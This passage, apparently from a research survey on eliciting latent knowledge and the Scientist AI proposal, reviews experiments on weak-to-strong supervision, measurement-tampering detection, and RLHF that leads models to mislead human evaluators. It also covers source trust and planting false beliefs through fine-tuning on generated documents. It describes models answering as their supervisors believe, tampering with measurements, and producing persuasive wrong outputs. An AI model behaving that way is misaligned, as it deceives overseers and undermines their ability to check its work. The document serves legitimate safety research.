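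The preference for short explanations therefore corrects a shared error if someone has measured the error's consequences. It can correct the brain claim, because scans show activity throughout the brain and injuries to many parts of it do harm. When what people say is the only evidence, the same preference favors the error, because "they are right" is usually a shorter explanation than "they are wrong, for the following reason".

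A system could use past mistakes to help with this. After learning about ulcers and similar cases, it could describe "a profession was wrong for a generation" once and reuse the description. If the next such error took only 10 extra bits to describe, its starting odds would be about 1 to 1,000 instead of 1 to 10⁶⁰, and a modest amount of evidence could reveal it. The system would still have to be uncertain about a popular claim that happened to be true, but we should want that uncertainty when nobody has checked the claim.

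### What the question refers to

The bacterial model has one variable for what causes ulcers and another for what doctors believe. When a user asks whether stress causes most ulcers, the Predictor should use the first variable to give the probability that it does. In the formalism, the Predictor does this by definition, but a network has to learn from the data what the words refer to, and it might learn to answer as if "X is true" meant "informed people conclude X".

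Assumption 4.11 is that the trained Predictor won't confidently rule out the intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues rely on the constraints from paraphrases, measurements and contradictions. They add that a deviant meaning would need a longer description, so it would have to explain the data better to make up for the added length.

The extra description may be short, perhaps a few dozen bits in total, because "Read every claim as what informed people conclude" is a single rule that covers all claims. The rule would also offset some of that length by predicting the records better, since most of them are things people wrote, and people's beliefs predict their writing more directly than the facts do. Evidence against the rule comes from cases where fact and informed opinion differ. Verified facts provide little of this evidence, since informed people tend to accept a fact once somebody has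 verified it.

Dates make the test harder to pass. Later biopsies and cures are evidence that bacteria were already causing ulcers in 1950, when informed people blamed stress. If the variable for "bacteria caused ulcers in 1950" followed the opinion of the time, it would fit this evidence badly. But it would fit well if it followed what informed people would conclude after a thorough investigation. This meaning differs from the truth only where even a thorough investigation would mislead people. It corresponds to the ideal observer in the SmartVault, who still misses an attack based on unknown physics. So the constraints on meaning probably exclude a crude human simulator but not this refined one, which would be very useful but could fail in exactly the situations that ELK is about.

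If the Predictor is unsure which meaning applies, it should average over them. Suppose a plan has a 0.5 chance of causing harm, but experts would put it at 0.01. Even if the Predictor gives the intended meaning a probability of only 0.1, its answer will be

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

which is enough to trigger a guardrail set at 1 per cent. The averaging protects us only while the network treats the meaning as an open question. Once it has settled on expert opinion, it will answer 0.01.

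The worry has a more general form in logic. Logicians call a list of sentences true under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a condition to each predicate. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent list of sentences in first-order logic, the standard formal language, is true under at least one interpretation. So if all the training records are true under some interpretation, that is weak evidence that the words mean what we intended.

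Some unintended interpretations do no harm. For example, "the diamond" could refer to a glass copy, "the copy" to the diamond, and "is in the vault" could mean "is the counterpart of something in the vault". "The diamond is in the vault" would still be true exactly when the real diamond is in the vault, so a user who sees only the probabilities of whole sentences would never be misled. A harmful interpretation agrees with the intended one on the training records but differs elsewhere. If "the diamond is in the vault" means that the camera shows it there, every record of an easy case is still true, but the answer about the hidden theft is wrong.

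The Scientist AI has an advantage here over the reporter in the ELK report. The reporter interprets a predictor that is already complete, and is corrected only by the trainers' labels. In the Scientist AI, the same network estimates the probability that the diamond is there and uses it to predict other things, such as the reading on a scale under the pedestal. If the network confuses the diamond with its image, it will get the reading wrong. This check works only if the network actually bases its predictions on the named statements. Bengio and colleagues concede that its internal layers may contain knowledge that never appears in words.

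### Limits on learning meaning from text

A separate line of research asks how much meaning anyone can recover from text at all. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, treat communication as a speaker with an intended meaning M who produces an utterance U in a context C. They split the uncertainty that the words alone leave about the meaning into two parts:

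H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first part of the uncertainty remains even for a listener who knows the context, and only the context can resolve the second. From the total, the paper derives an upper limit on how often any system that sees only the utterance can recover the intended meaning, however much text it has trained on.

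One of Cheng and Cotterell's tests uses about 905,000 lines of Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and a fifth of the lines omit one. The models must pick the intended pronoun from 12 options, and the highest achievable accuracy is about 93 per cent. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" is right 85 per cent of the time, and the six models tested did little better.

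Before the Scientist AI can estimate whether a claim is true, it has to work out which claim the speaker made. "It's safe now" in a chat log might refer to a ladder or a database, and if the system picks the wrong one, it will treat the remark as evidence about the wrong thing. The source, venue and date attached to each communication act supply part of the context, but not what the speakers could see. The problem should be worst for short, casual remarks and slight for encyclopaedia articles.

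The ceiling concerns what speakers mean, so it doesn't show that a network can't learn what an explicit sentence refers to. A 2021 result by Merrill and colleagues, which Cheng and Cotterell summarise, is more relevant to that question. It proves that in some languages, not even a perfect learner with unlimited text can work out whether two expressions refer to the same thing. The proof doesn't establish that English is one of those languages, but it is still relevant to the Scientist AI because that system's measurements also reach the network as written statements.

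### The impossibility theorem and the part of ELK that remains

Friedl and colleagues say their results cover the Scientist AI, while its designers say they need only part of a solution to ELK. These positions are compatible if we consider what selects the honest system in each case.

If the engineer overlooks a subtle kind of fault, a system trained to match her verdict calls the faulty code correct. The Scientist AI treats her verdict as a record, and whether she will pass the code is a separate question from whether the code is correct. The right answer might be 0.95 for the first question and 0.02 for the second. Nobody scores the second answer against her verdict, so the theorem about evaluators who make learnable mistakes doesn't apply directly.

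The 0.02 has to come from something else. Suppose the dataset contains 100 snippets with this feature, and the engineer passed 95 of them. If somebody ran ten of those 95 and all ten crashed, the posterior can give more weight to a model in which she has a blind spot, and little weight to her verdicts on the other 85. If nobody ran any, her verdicts also fit a model in which the feature is harmless and she is right. Which model gets more weight then depends on the prior.

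The other theorem, about evaluators who make no mistakes in training, assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between all systems with a perfect score. Requirement 3.34 rules out this indifference by stipulation. J is zero only if the Predictor agrees with the posterior on every question, including those about hidden thefts. If the posterior probability that the diamond is safe is 0.1 and a human simulator answers 0.95, J is positive, even if the simulator is perfect on everything people can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on checkable cases can't distinguish such a simulator from a Predictor that matches the posterior. To distinguish them in the Scientist AI, the prior has to treat some explanations of the footage as more probable than others, and the semantics has to tie the word "diamond" to the diamond.

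So the theorem and the proposal are consistent with each other. The theorem would matter again if designers could evaluate J only on questions that people can check, or if "X is true" came to mean that an evaluator believes X. Friedl and colleagues assume that both sides understand a question the same way, but the Scientist AI has to acquire that shared understanding through training.

The two papers also define honesty differently. Suppose the network's internal layers encode that the diamond is gone, but it outputs a probability of 0.6 that the diamond is safe. Friedl and colleagues would call this dishonest, because the answer isn't the system's own best guess. By the Scientist AI's definition, it is an error of approximation, which further training should reduce. It also doesn't violate epistemic caution, since 0.6 isn't a confident answer.

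Bengio and colleagues argue that they can tolerate such gaps because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Their safety theorem bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training begins, and the most that training could multiply that share. To show why the first should be tiny, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

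A shift in meaning would cause the mistakes to occur together. Suppose "this reply will harm the user" came to mean "clinicians would judge this reply harmful", and the chatbot's influence was too gradual for clinicians to notice. All 10,000 judgements could then be wrong for the same reason. If the probability of such a shift were 1 in 1,000, the probability of the harm would also be on the order of 1 in 1,000.

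The paper answers that a shift of this kind must be rare among Predictors with similar loss, and that training does not favour it because nothing in training rewards harm. But training could favour it anyway, because expert opinion is a good predictor of what people write. The safety argument does not need a full solution to ELK, as its designers say, but it still seems to need the part that prevents "harmful" from meaning "harmful as far as people can tell".

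### Moral and vague claims

For some sentences, such as "torture is wrong", it is unclear whether there is any fact that would make them true or false. Recording only that somebody said the sentence avoids this question in the dataset, but not in the hidden variables. Requirement 4.6 calls for a variable for the truth of every asserted claim, so someone has to decide whether the sentence asserts one. If it does, the Predictor must give it a probability. No measurement bears directly on whether torture is wrong, so that probability may depend on the prior, as in the top row of the table. If the sentence doesn't assert a claim, users can ask only what people think about torture. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between these options for every moral statement.

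Vague claims cause a milder version of the problem. If the Predictor gives "this man is tall" a probability of 0.5, the man may be a borderline height, such as 178 centimetres, or the Predictor may lack information about his height. We could instead ask whether most English speakers would call him tall. Predicting what people would say is the right target for words like this, because usage determines what counts as tall.

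The designers can't leave all such questions to the users, because the guardrail needs a definition of harm. They say that choosing one is a very difficult normative decision that people should make, and they suggest that a definition that withstood determined attempts to exploit it might already solve the alignment problem. They argue that their definition can be looser because it affects only what the guardrail blocks, and because the Predictor can take several interpretations into account. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that "severe harm" includes financial ruin, and a plan has a 0.6 chance of ruining someone financially. That interpretation alone adds 0.12 to the estimated probability of harm, which is enough for a cautious guardrail to block the plan.

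## Experiments with flawed human supervision

The theorems about evaluation simulators don't establish how often training produces one. Researchers can measure this on tasks where they know the right answers but train the model with flawed supervision, such as another model's guesses, deliberately wrong labels, or the approval of people in a hurry. They then check whether the model gives the right answer or its supervisor's.

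### A small model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to stand in for fallible humans. Working at OpenAI, they fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels alone. To find the ceiling, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

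(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that simulated its teacher perfectly would also be right 60 per cent of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. One of the three tasks comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to turn a language model into a chatbot. RLHF first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

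| Task | Share of the gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

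The student models outperformed their teacher models in almost every setting, but they gained least on the task closest to real chatbot training. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Two changes helped on some tasks. In chess, students did better when models of intermediate size formed a chain, each teaching the next. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. The extra term changes the training target, so the student can reach the lowest loss without matching the teacher.

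### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student trained to fit its teacher's labels should learn to imitate the teacher perfectly. Their students trained briefly on limited data but still moved toward imitation. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on the language benchmarks and 5 on the preference task, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

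How often a student agrees with its teacher also reveals whether it has copied the teacher's mistakes. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so the two must have shared some mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows a student copying its teacher's mistakes in one run of a small artificial task and mostly avoiding them in another. In the first run, the student learned all of the teacher's labels for 75 examples and did about as well as the teacher on new ones. In the second, which used a different amount of data, the student was almost always right on new examples and matched the training labels only about as often as the teacher was right.

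Larger students shared fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. If more capable models always found it easier to simulate their supervisors, we would expect the opposite. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller models, at least when data are limited. In a first test with different kinds of errors, students gained more when the errors were harder to imitate.

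### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Later work examines which of a teacher's mistakes a student can avoid. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student that starts at 60 per cent accuracy can reach 75 after learning from a teacher at 70, and attributes the gain to differences in what the two models have already learned. It tests whether the similarity of a pair before training predicts the student's gain, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the original language tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites the result as evidence that gains depend on more than the teacher's accuracy. It adds that a student learns some of the teacher's errors but not others, so the most accurate teacher may not be the best one.

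A common inequality in the theory of these experiments, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) sets out, is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder. With a teacher's error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.12 and an ε of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.20. So as long as ε is small, more disagreement with the teacher lowers the limit on the student's error. In the ideal case, ε is zero because the student's predictions equal the average of the teachers that could have produced such a student. Averaging removes mistakes that vary from teacher to teacher, but not mistakes that every teacher makes.

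Systematic errors are harder to escape for this reason. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a strong model trained on biased labels does not converge to the true function as the data grow. In one of its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with a misleading correlation, for example with a demographic group. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Like the confidence term in the original experiments, this can help only if the student is confident about the right things.

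### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 20 + 30 = 60 true and 20 + 30 = 50 false. When asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he bases his answer on whether the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". The researchers fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

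Since Bob's answers are wrong by design, Mallen and colleagues looked for the right ones in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to predict the answers given under Alice's name, and then applied them to prompts with Bob's name. A probe could fit the training data by predicting either the correct answer or what the model is about to output, because the two are the same on every prompt with Alice. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the cases people can check.

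On Bob's prompts, the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's mistakes and one trained on Alice's correct answers. It recovered 75 per cent when the test questions were harder than the training questions. Probes on the middle layers carried over to Bob's prompts more reliably than probes on later layers. A separate method, which flags unusual activations, detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

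A network can therefore represent the right answer internally even when its output is wrong, and a probe trained on easy questions can often find it. But fine-tuning had taught each network both the right and the wrong answers, with a single name determining which it gave. People can't train a network this way on questions they can't answer, because they don't have the right answers to pair with "Alice".

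### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is a list containing a "Diamond" object, and a robber and a protector run commands that may change it. Three measurements check whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and other commands rewrite the remaining two checks, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

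The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive but the diamond is missing, and in 40 per cent all three are positive and the diamond is there. The task is to tell these two cases apart without correct labels for any untrusted program. Ordinary fine-tuning may produce a model that only predicts whether all three measurements will be positive, which does not distinguish the two cases.

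One technique trains a probe to distinguish trusted programs from programs whose measurements contradict one another, where at least one measurement must be wrong. The hope is that the probe will also recognise tampering that falsifies every measurement. The post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* says the technique "sometimes generalizes". Across four datasets, the techniques Roger and colleagues tested beat simple baselines in most cases but did not reach the best possible performance.

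Unlike the quirky models, these models were not fine-tuned on correct answers for the hard cases, which makes the test closer to ELK. However, the researchers wrote the 76 templates for hard actions by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same techniques would catch tampering that a capable system devised.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A probe trained on questions people can check is useful only if it also works on questions they can't. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too favourable because nothing in the data stood out more than truth. They tested several prompting and probing methods, including a probe trained only on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger.

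In one experiment, the model had to say which of two solutions to a school maths problem was correct. The researchers added a sentence saying which answer a professor believed was right, and picked that answer at random from the two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether public statements, including comments by politicians, were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

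The easy-to-hard probe did better at spotting malicious computer commands. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no other method scored above 0.75, but this probe reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B because it didn't use those examples. With the 8B model, it scored only 0.67. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the methods assigned similar confidence to both.

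The results make the 75 per cent recovered from quirky models look less dependable. A probe trained on easy questions may pick up truth, but a prominent human opinion in the prompt can shift its output away from the truth, which is the kind of failure expected of a human simulator. Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuned models or weak-to-strong training, so their results do not show whether a stated opinion would mislead those models as much.

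### Training for approval

The experiments above all used a model, a rule or a measurement as the supervisor. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) recruited people to judge models' outputs. They trained Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and they trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. The rewards in training imitated human judgement. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The researchers then had 35 freelancers judge answers and 10 students judge programs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes per question and ten minutes per program.

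| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs became barely more correct. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

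The evaluators also stated how confident they were, but the payments did not form a proper scoring rule. For each program, evaluators earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for answering "unsure". An evaluator who had no idea could therefore expect $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the stated confidence levels as probabilities.

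They also tried a type of probe that had worked almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993) on a model trained to write faulty code when a trigger appeared. On their own models, it did little better than guessing. This is a reason for caution about results from the quirky models, whose mistakes also depend on a trigger that researchers chose.

In a 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what the main experiment shows. They found that the code had shortened the passages so much that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. In the general-preference setting, they restored the full text, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 per cent to 72 during RLHF, whereas the original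 model had stayed near 50. When they withheld the text again but kept their other changes, the new model barely exceeded chance. They reran only this setting and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut off during training, and they suspect that a tight limit on output length encouraged dense code.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from members of the original team. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice. They withheld the passage from the reward model to represent people without time to check a long text.

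That is a reasonable model of a weak evaluator, but a human simulator must also know something its evaluator doesn't, and a model that hasn't seen the relevant part of the passage usually doesn't. The original passage experiments therefore show that training for approval can make wrong answers more persuasive when neither the model nor the evaluator has the information to find the right one. In the corrected version, both had that information, and accuracy improved. Neither version tests ELK's central case, in which the model has the information and the evaluator doesn't. The programming results come closer, since most of the problems were complete and the reward checked only two simple tests.

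*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment that supports the general concern. RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and more often used empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it in standard RLHF.

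### Why some models went beyond their supervisors

Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with the highest possible score copies every learnable mistake, but the students that did best stopped well short of that score. Pretraining had probably made the right answer so much easier for them to compute than the teacher's mistake that, in the earlier inequality, λ(C_S − C_T) was greater than ε. A learner that prefers simple functions would then accept a slightly worse fit to the labels. The fall in accuracy with further training suggests that the right answer's advantage can wear off as the student fits the labels more closely.

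Random mistakes also give a student model little to copy, but it can learn systematic ones. How easily it learns them depends on what it already represents. Bob's rule about first digits had to be taught, whereas political leaning and a professor's opinion were already prominent in Llama.

The main reason to doubt that the weak-to-strong results will carry over to human supervisors is that, as Burns and colleagues warn, a weaker model's errors may not resemble human ones. A language model has seen little that would help it predict a smaller network's mistakes, but it has read an enormous amount about what people believe and how they go wrong. Burns and colleagues add that the strong models in their experiments had also seen people do these tasks well during pretraining, which won't be true of tasks beyond human ability. To address the first problem directly, they suggest having eight- and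 nine-year-olds provide the labels and seeing whether a large model learns to answer like a child.

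## Experiments on separating what was said from what is so

The Scientist AI has to record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ made a claim about the Earth, but not treat the claim as true. Ordinary language models learn from raw text, without the labels that contextualization would add. If they confuse what a source said with what is true, the distinction isn't easy to learn, but a model trained on labelled records might still learn it.

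### Learning something and hearing it said

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much one added sentence changes a model's probabilities. Each item describes a scene and asks how likely some statement about it is. For example, wet ground and people with umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but an added sentence about a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The models gave a probability with and without the added sentence, which followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

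The table shows the average movement in the expected direction, in percentage points, for six of the 15 set-ups.

| Model | Movement when learned | Movement when reported | Share of moves in the wrong direction, learned → reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% → 7.9% |
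| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% → 17.3% |

Thirteen of the 15 set-ups moved reliably less in response to a report, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model. So most of these models respond differently to the two wordings, but the difference is modest.

Jhang doesn't say how large the discount should be, because the dataset gives only the direction in which each sentence should move the answer. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea. Let u be the probability of the new sentence before anyone mentions it and t its probability after the report. If the report matters only because the sentence might be true, it should produce a fraction

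(t − u) / (1 − u)

of the movement that certain knowledge would produce. For gpt-6.1-sol the fraction is 19.9/25.3, or 0.79. If u is 0.5, the model is responding as if an anonymous report made the sentence 89 per cent likely. The earlier example of a source that asserts true claims with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.3 gives t = 0.73 and a fraction of only 0.45. More trust than that may be reasonable for harmless remarks about everyday scenes, where people have little reason to lie.

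The moves in the wrong direction are harder to excuse. The fraction is positive whenever people are more likely to say the sentence if it is true, so a report should move the probability less, but in the same direction. But reversals became more common in all six set-ups in the table. Noise may explain part of the increase, since a smaller movement is easier to reverse by chance. When Jhang asked the same question twice, Qwen3-8B's answers differed by 9.6 points on average and gpt-6.1-sol's by 2.3. OLMo-2 also discounted only the reports that should raise the probability. Those sentences moved it by 14.4 points when learned and 4.7 when reported, while sentences that should lower it moved it by about 26 points either way. There is no obvious reason why an anonymous speaker would be less reliable about one kind of sentence than the other.

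### Claims that the model knows to be false

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested models on claims that the models had already shown they knew to be false. They took 3,462 facts, replaced each answer with a wrong one, and phrased each false claim in 19 ways. For example, one phrasing attributed the claim that London is the capital of France to the World Factbook, and another said that somebody's brother believed it. The model then had to say whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. Du and colleagues counted the model as following the claim only if it said yes to London and no to Paris.

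Across 16 open-weight models with up to 30 billion parameters, reports of somebody's belief were on average among the least persuasive forms, as one would hope. Weak wording such as "might be" also persuaded less than average. Appeals to authority persuaded more than average, which is sensible as a general policy. Emotional appeals, a formal tone and the tone people use with small children also persuaded more, although none of them is evidence that a claim about a capital city is true. Hearsay ("I've heard that") was not significantly more or less persuasive than average.

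Some of these results may reflect compliance with the user rather than a mistake about France's capital. "Suppose London is the capital" and "Remember that London is the capital" were both persuasive, and both can be read as requests to go along with the claim. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen models showed no such trend.

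Models also make the opposite mistake from a human simulator, letting their view of the facts override the record of what somebody believes. If a user writes that she believes people use only a tenth of their brains and then asks whether she believes it, the correct answer is yes. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that GPT-4 and other models of the time often failed to acknowledge such a belief when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) studies the same error with 18 different verbs of belief, and with instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. A system that needs accurate communication acts has to avoid both mistakes.

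### Repetition and reputation

The Scientist AI would keep the source of every claim so that it could learn whom to trust. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources, so that they couldn't rely on what they knew about real ones. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference, even though the repetition, like the copied reports in the earlier example, added no evidence. Schuster also proposes a method that removes up to 79 per cent of the repetition bias and keeps at least 72.5 per cent of the original preferences.

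Other work suggests that these preferences are a poor guide to reliability. Jhang reports that Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a large test in 2026 in which models distinguished reliable from unreliable sources barely better than chance, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Turkish allows an unusually direct comparison because its verb endings can mark whether a speaker witnessed an event or only heard about it. Jhang cites a study in which people's answers consistently reflected the source's credibility, while the effect in language models was unstable and often reversed.

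A simple copying mechanism may cause part of the trouble. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked models questions such as which country Tokyo is in, with and without the sentence "Tokyo is part of France" in the prompt, and measured the probability of that sentence as a response. Across 26 models, a sentence was more probable when the prompt included it, even if it was false. The effect was smaller in larger models. They looked for the cause in three models and found that switching off 2 to 4 per cent of the attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) greatly reduced the effect without harming performance.

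This affects contextualization because a record that somebody said X has to contain X. However, Liu and Chu measured how likely a model was to write the sentence, whereas a Predictor would give the probability that the sentence is true. Making that distinction in the training objective might prevent the leak, but the copying mechanism could also influence the Predictor's probabilities.

A source can influence a model's summary even when the model is told to ignore it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise two sources while ignoring the unreliable one. When Reuters was the reliable source and the other was unknown, another language model judged that the unreliable source still influenced 43 per cent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29 per cent of those by GPT-4o and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are now old.

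### Learning which sources to believe

When a model processes a prompt, it has both the claim and its source available. During training, how much it learns from a document may be determined thousands of documents before the evidence about the source appears. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) studied the training case in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

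They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. The training data contained definitions, which linked a string to a person, and separate questions and answers about the strings, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers about abc were false of Socrates.

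In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions about the strings they defined. When the researchers then asked about these strings, the model did better on those defined with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, which arose because the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of definition. The effect was small but statistically clear. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. A weak version also appeared in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number task.

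*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a similar result with named sources. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and other training examples agreed with TechNews 75, 90 or 100 per cent of the time. The models learned to give the more reliable source's answer.

Both results support the hope that a network can learn from its data whom to believe, but in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the model followed the tags more than the evidence when the tags were right about 95 per cent of the time instead of always. It absorbed a wrong definition from the usually reliable source more readily than a correct one from the other source, even though it had seen answers that contradicted the wrong definition. This would be a problem in a system meant to find cases where a trusted profession is mistaken, as doctors were about ulcers.

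A third tag, which the model had never seen, also beat the reliable one when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. They couldn't explain this. The model may have mainly learned to discount the second tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the reliable tag came out ahead again.

The researchers also used probes to try to identify, from the model's activations, which tag had introduced a string. The probes failed in the standard format, where the tag came first. The researchers concluded that the model probably wasn't checking a claim's source when it answered. It seems instead to have discounted some definitions while learning them and kept no usable record of where they came from. The Scientist AI needs that record so that it can revise its beliefs if someone later exposes a trusted source as a fraud. A system that only absorbed some claims more strongly than others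 can't easily do so.

Metadata can also help during pretraining. *KoCo* (2026) adds a description of each document's source and type to its text, which lets the model distinguish a physics theorem from a passing social opinion. The trained model scored significantly better on a test of common misconceptions when the prompt listed the characteristics of a reliable source. However, the model is still trained to predict text, so it will repeat the errors that reliable sources share.

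### Documents that describe a false world

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if it were true. They fine-tuned the model on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the claim affected how the model handled related tasks, whether the belief survived challenges, and whether the model's internal representations of the claim resembled those of true statements.

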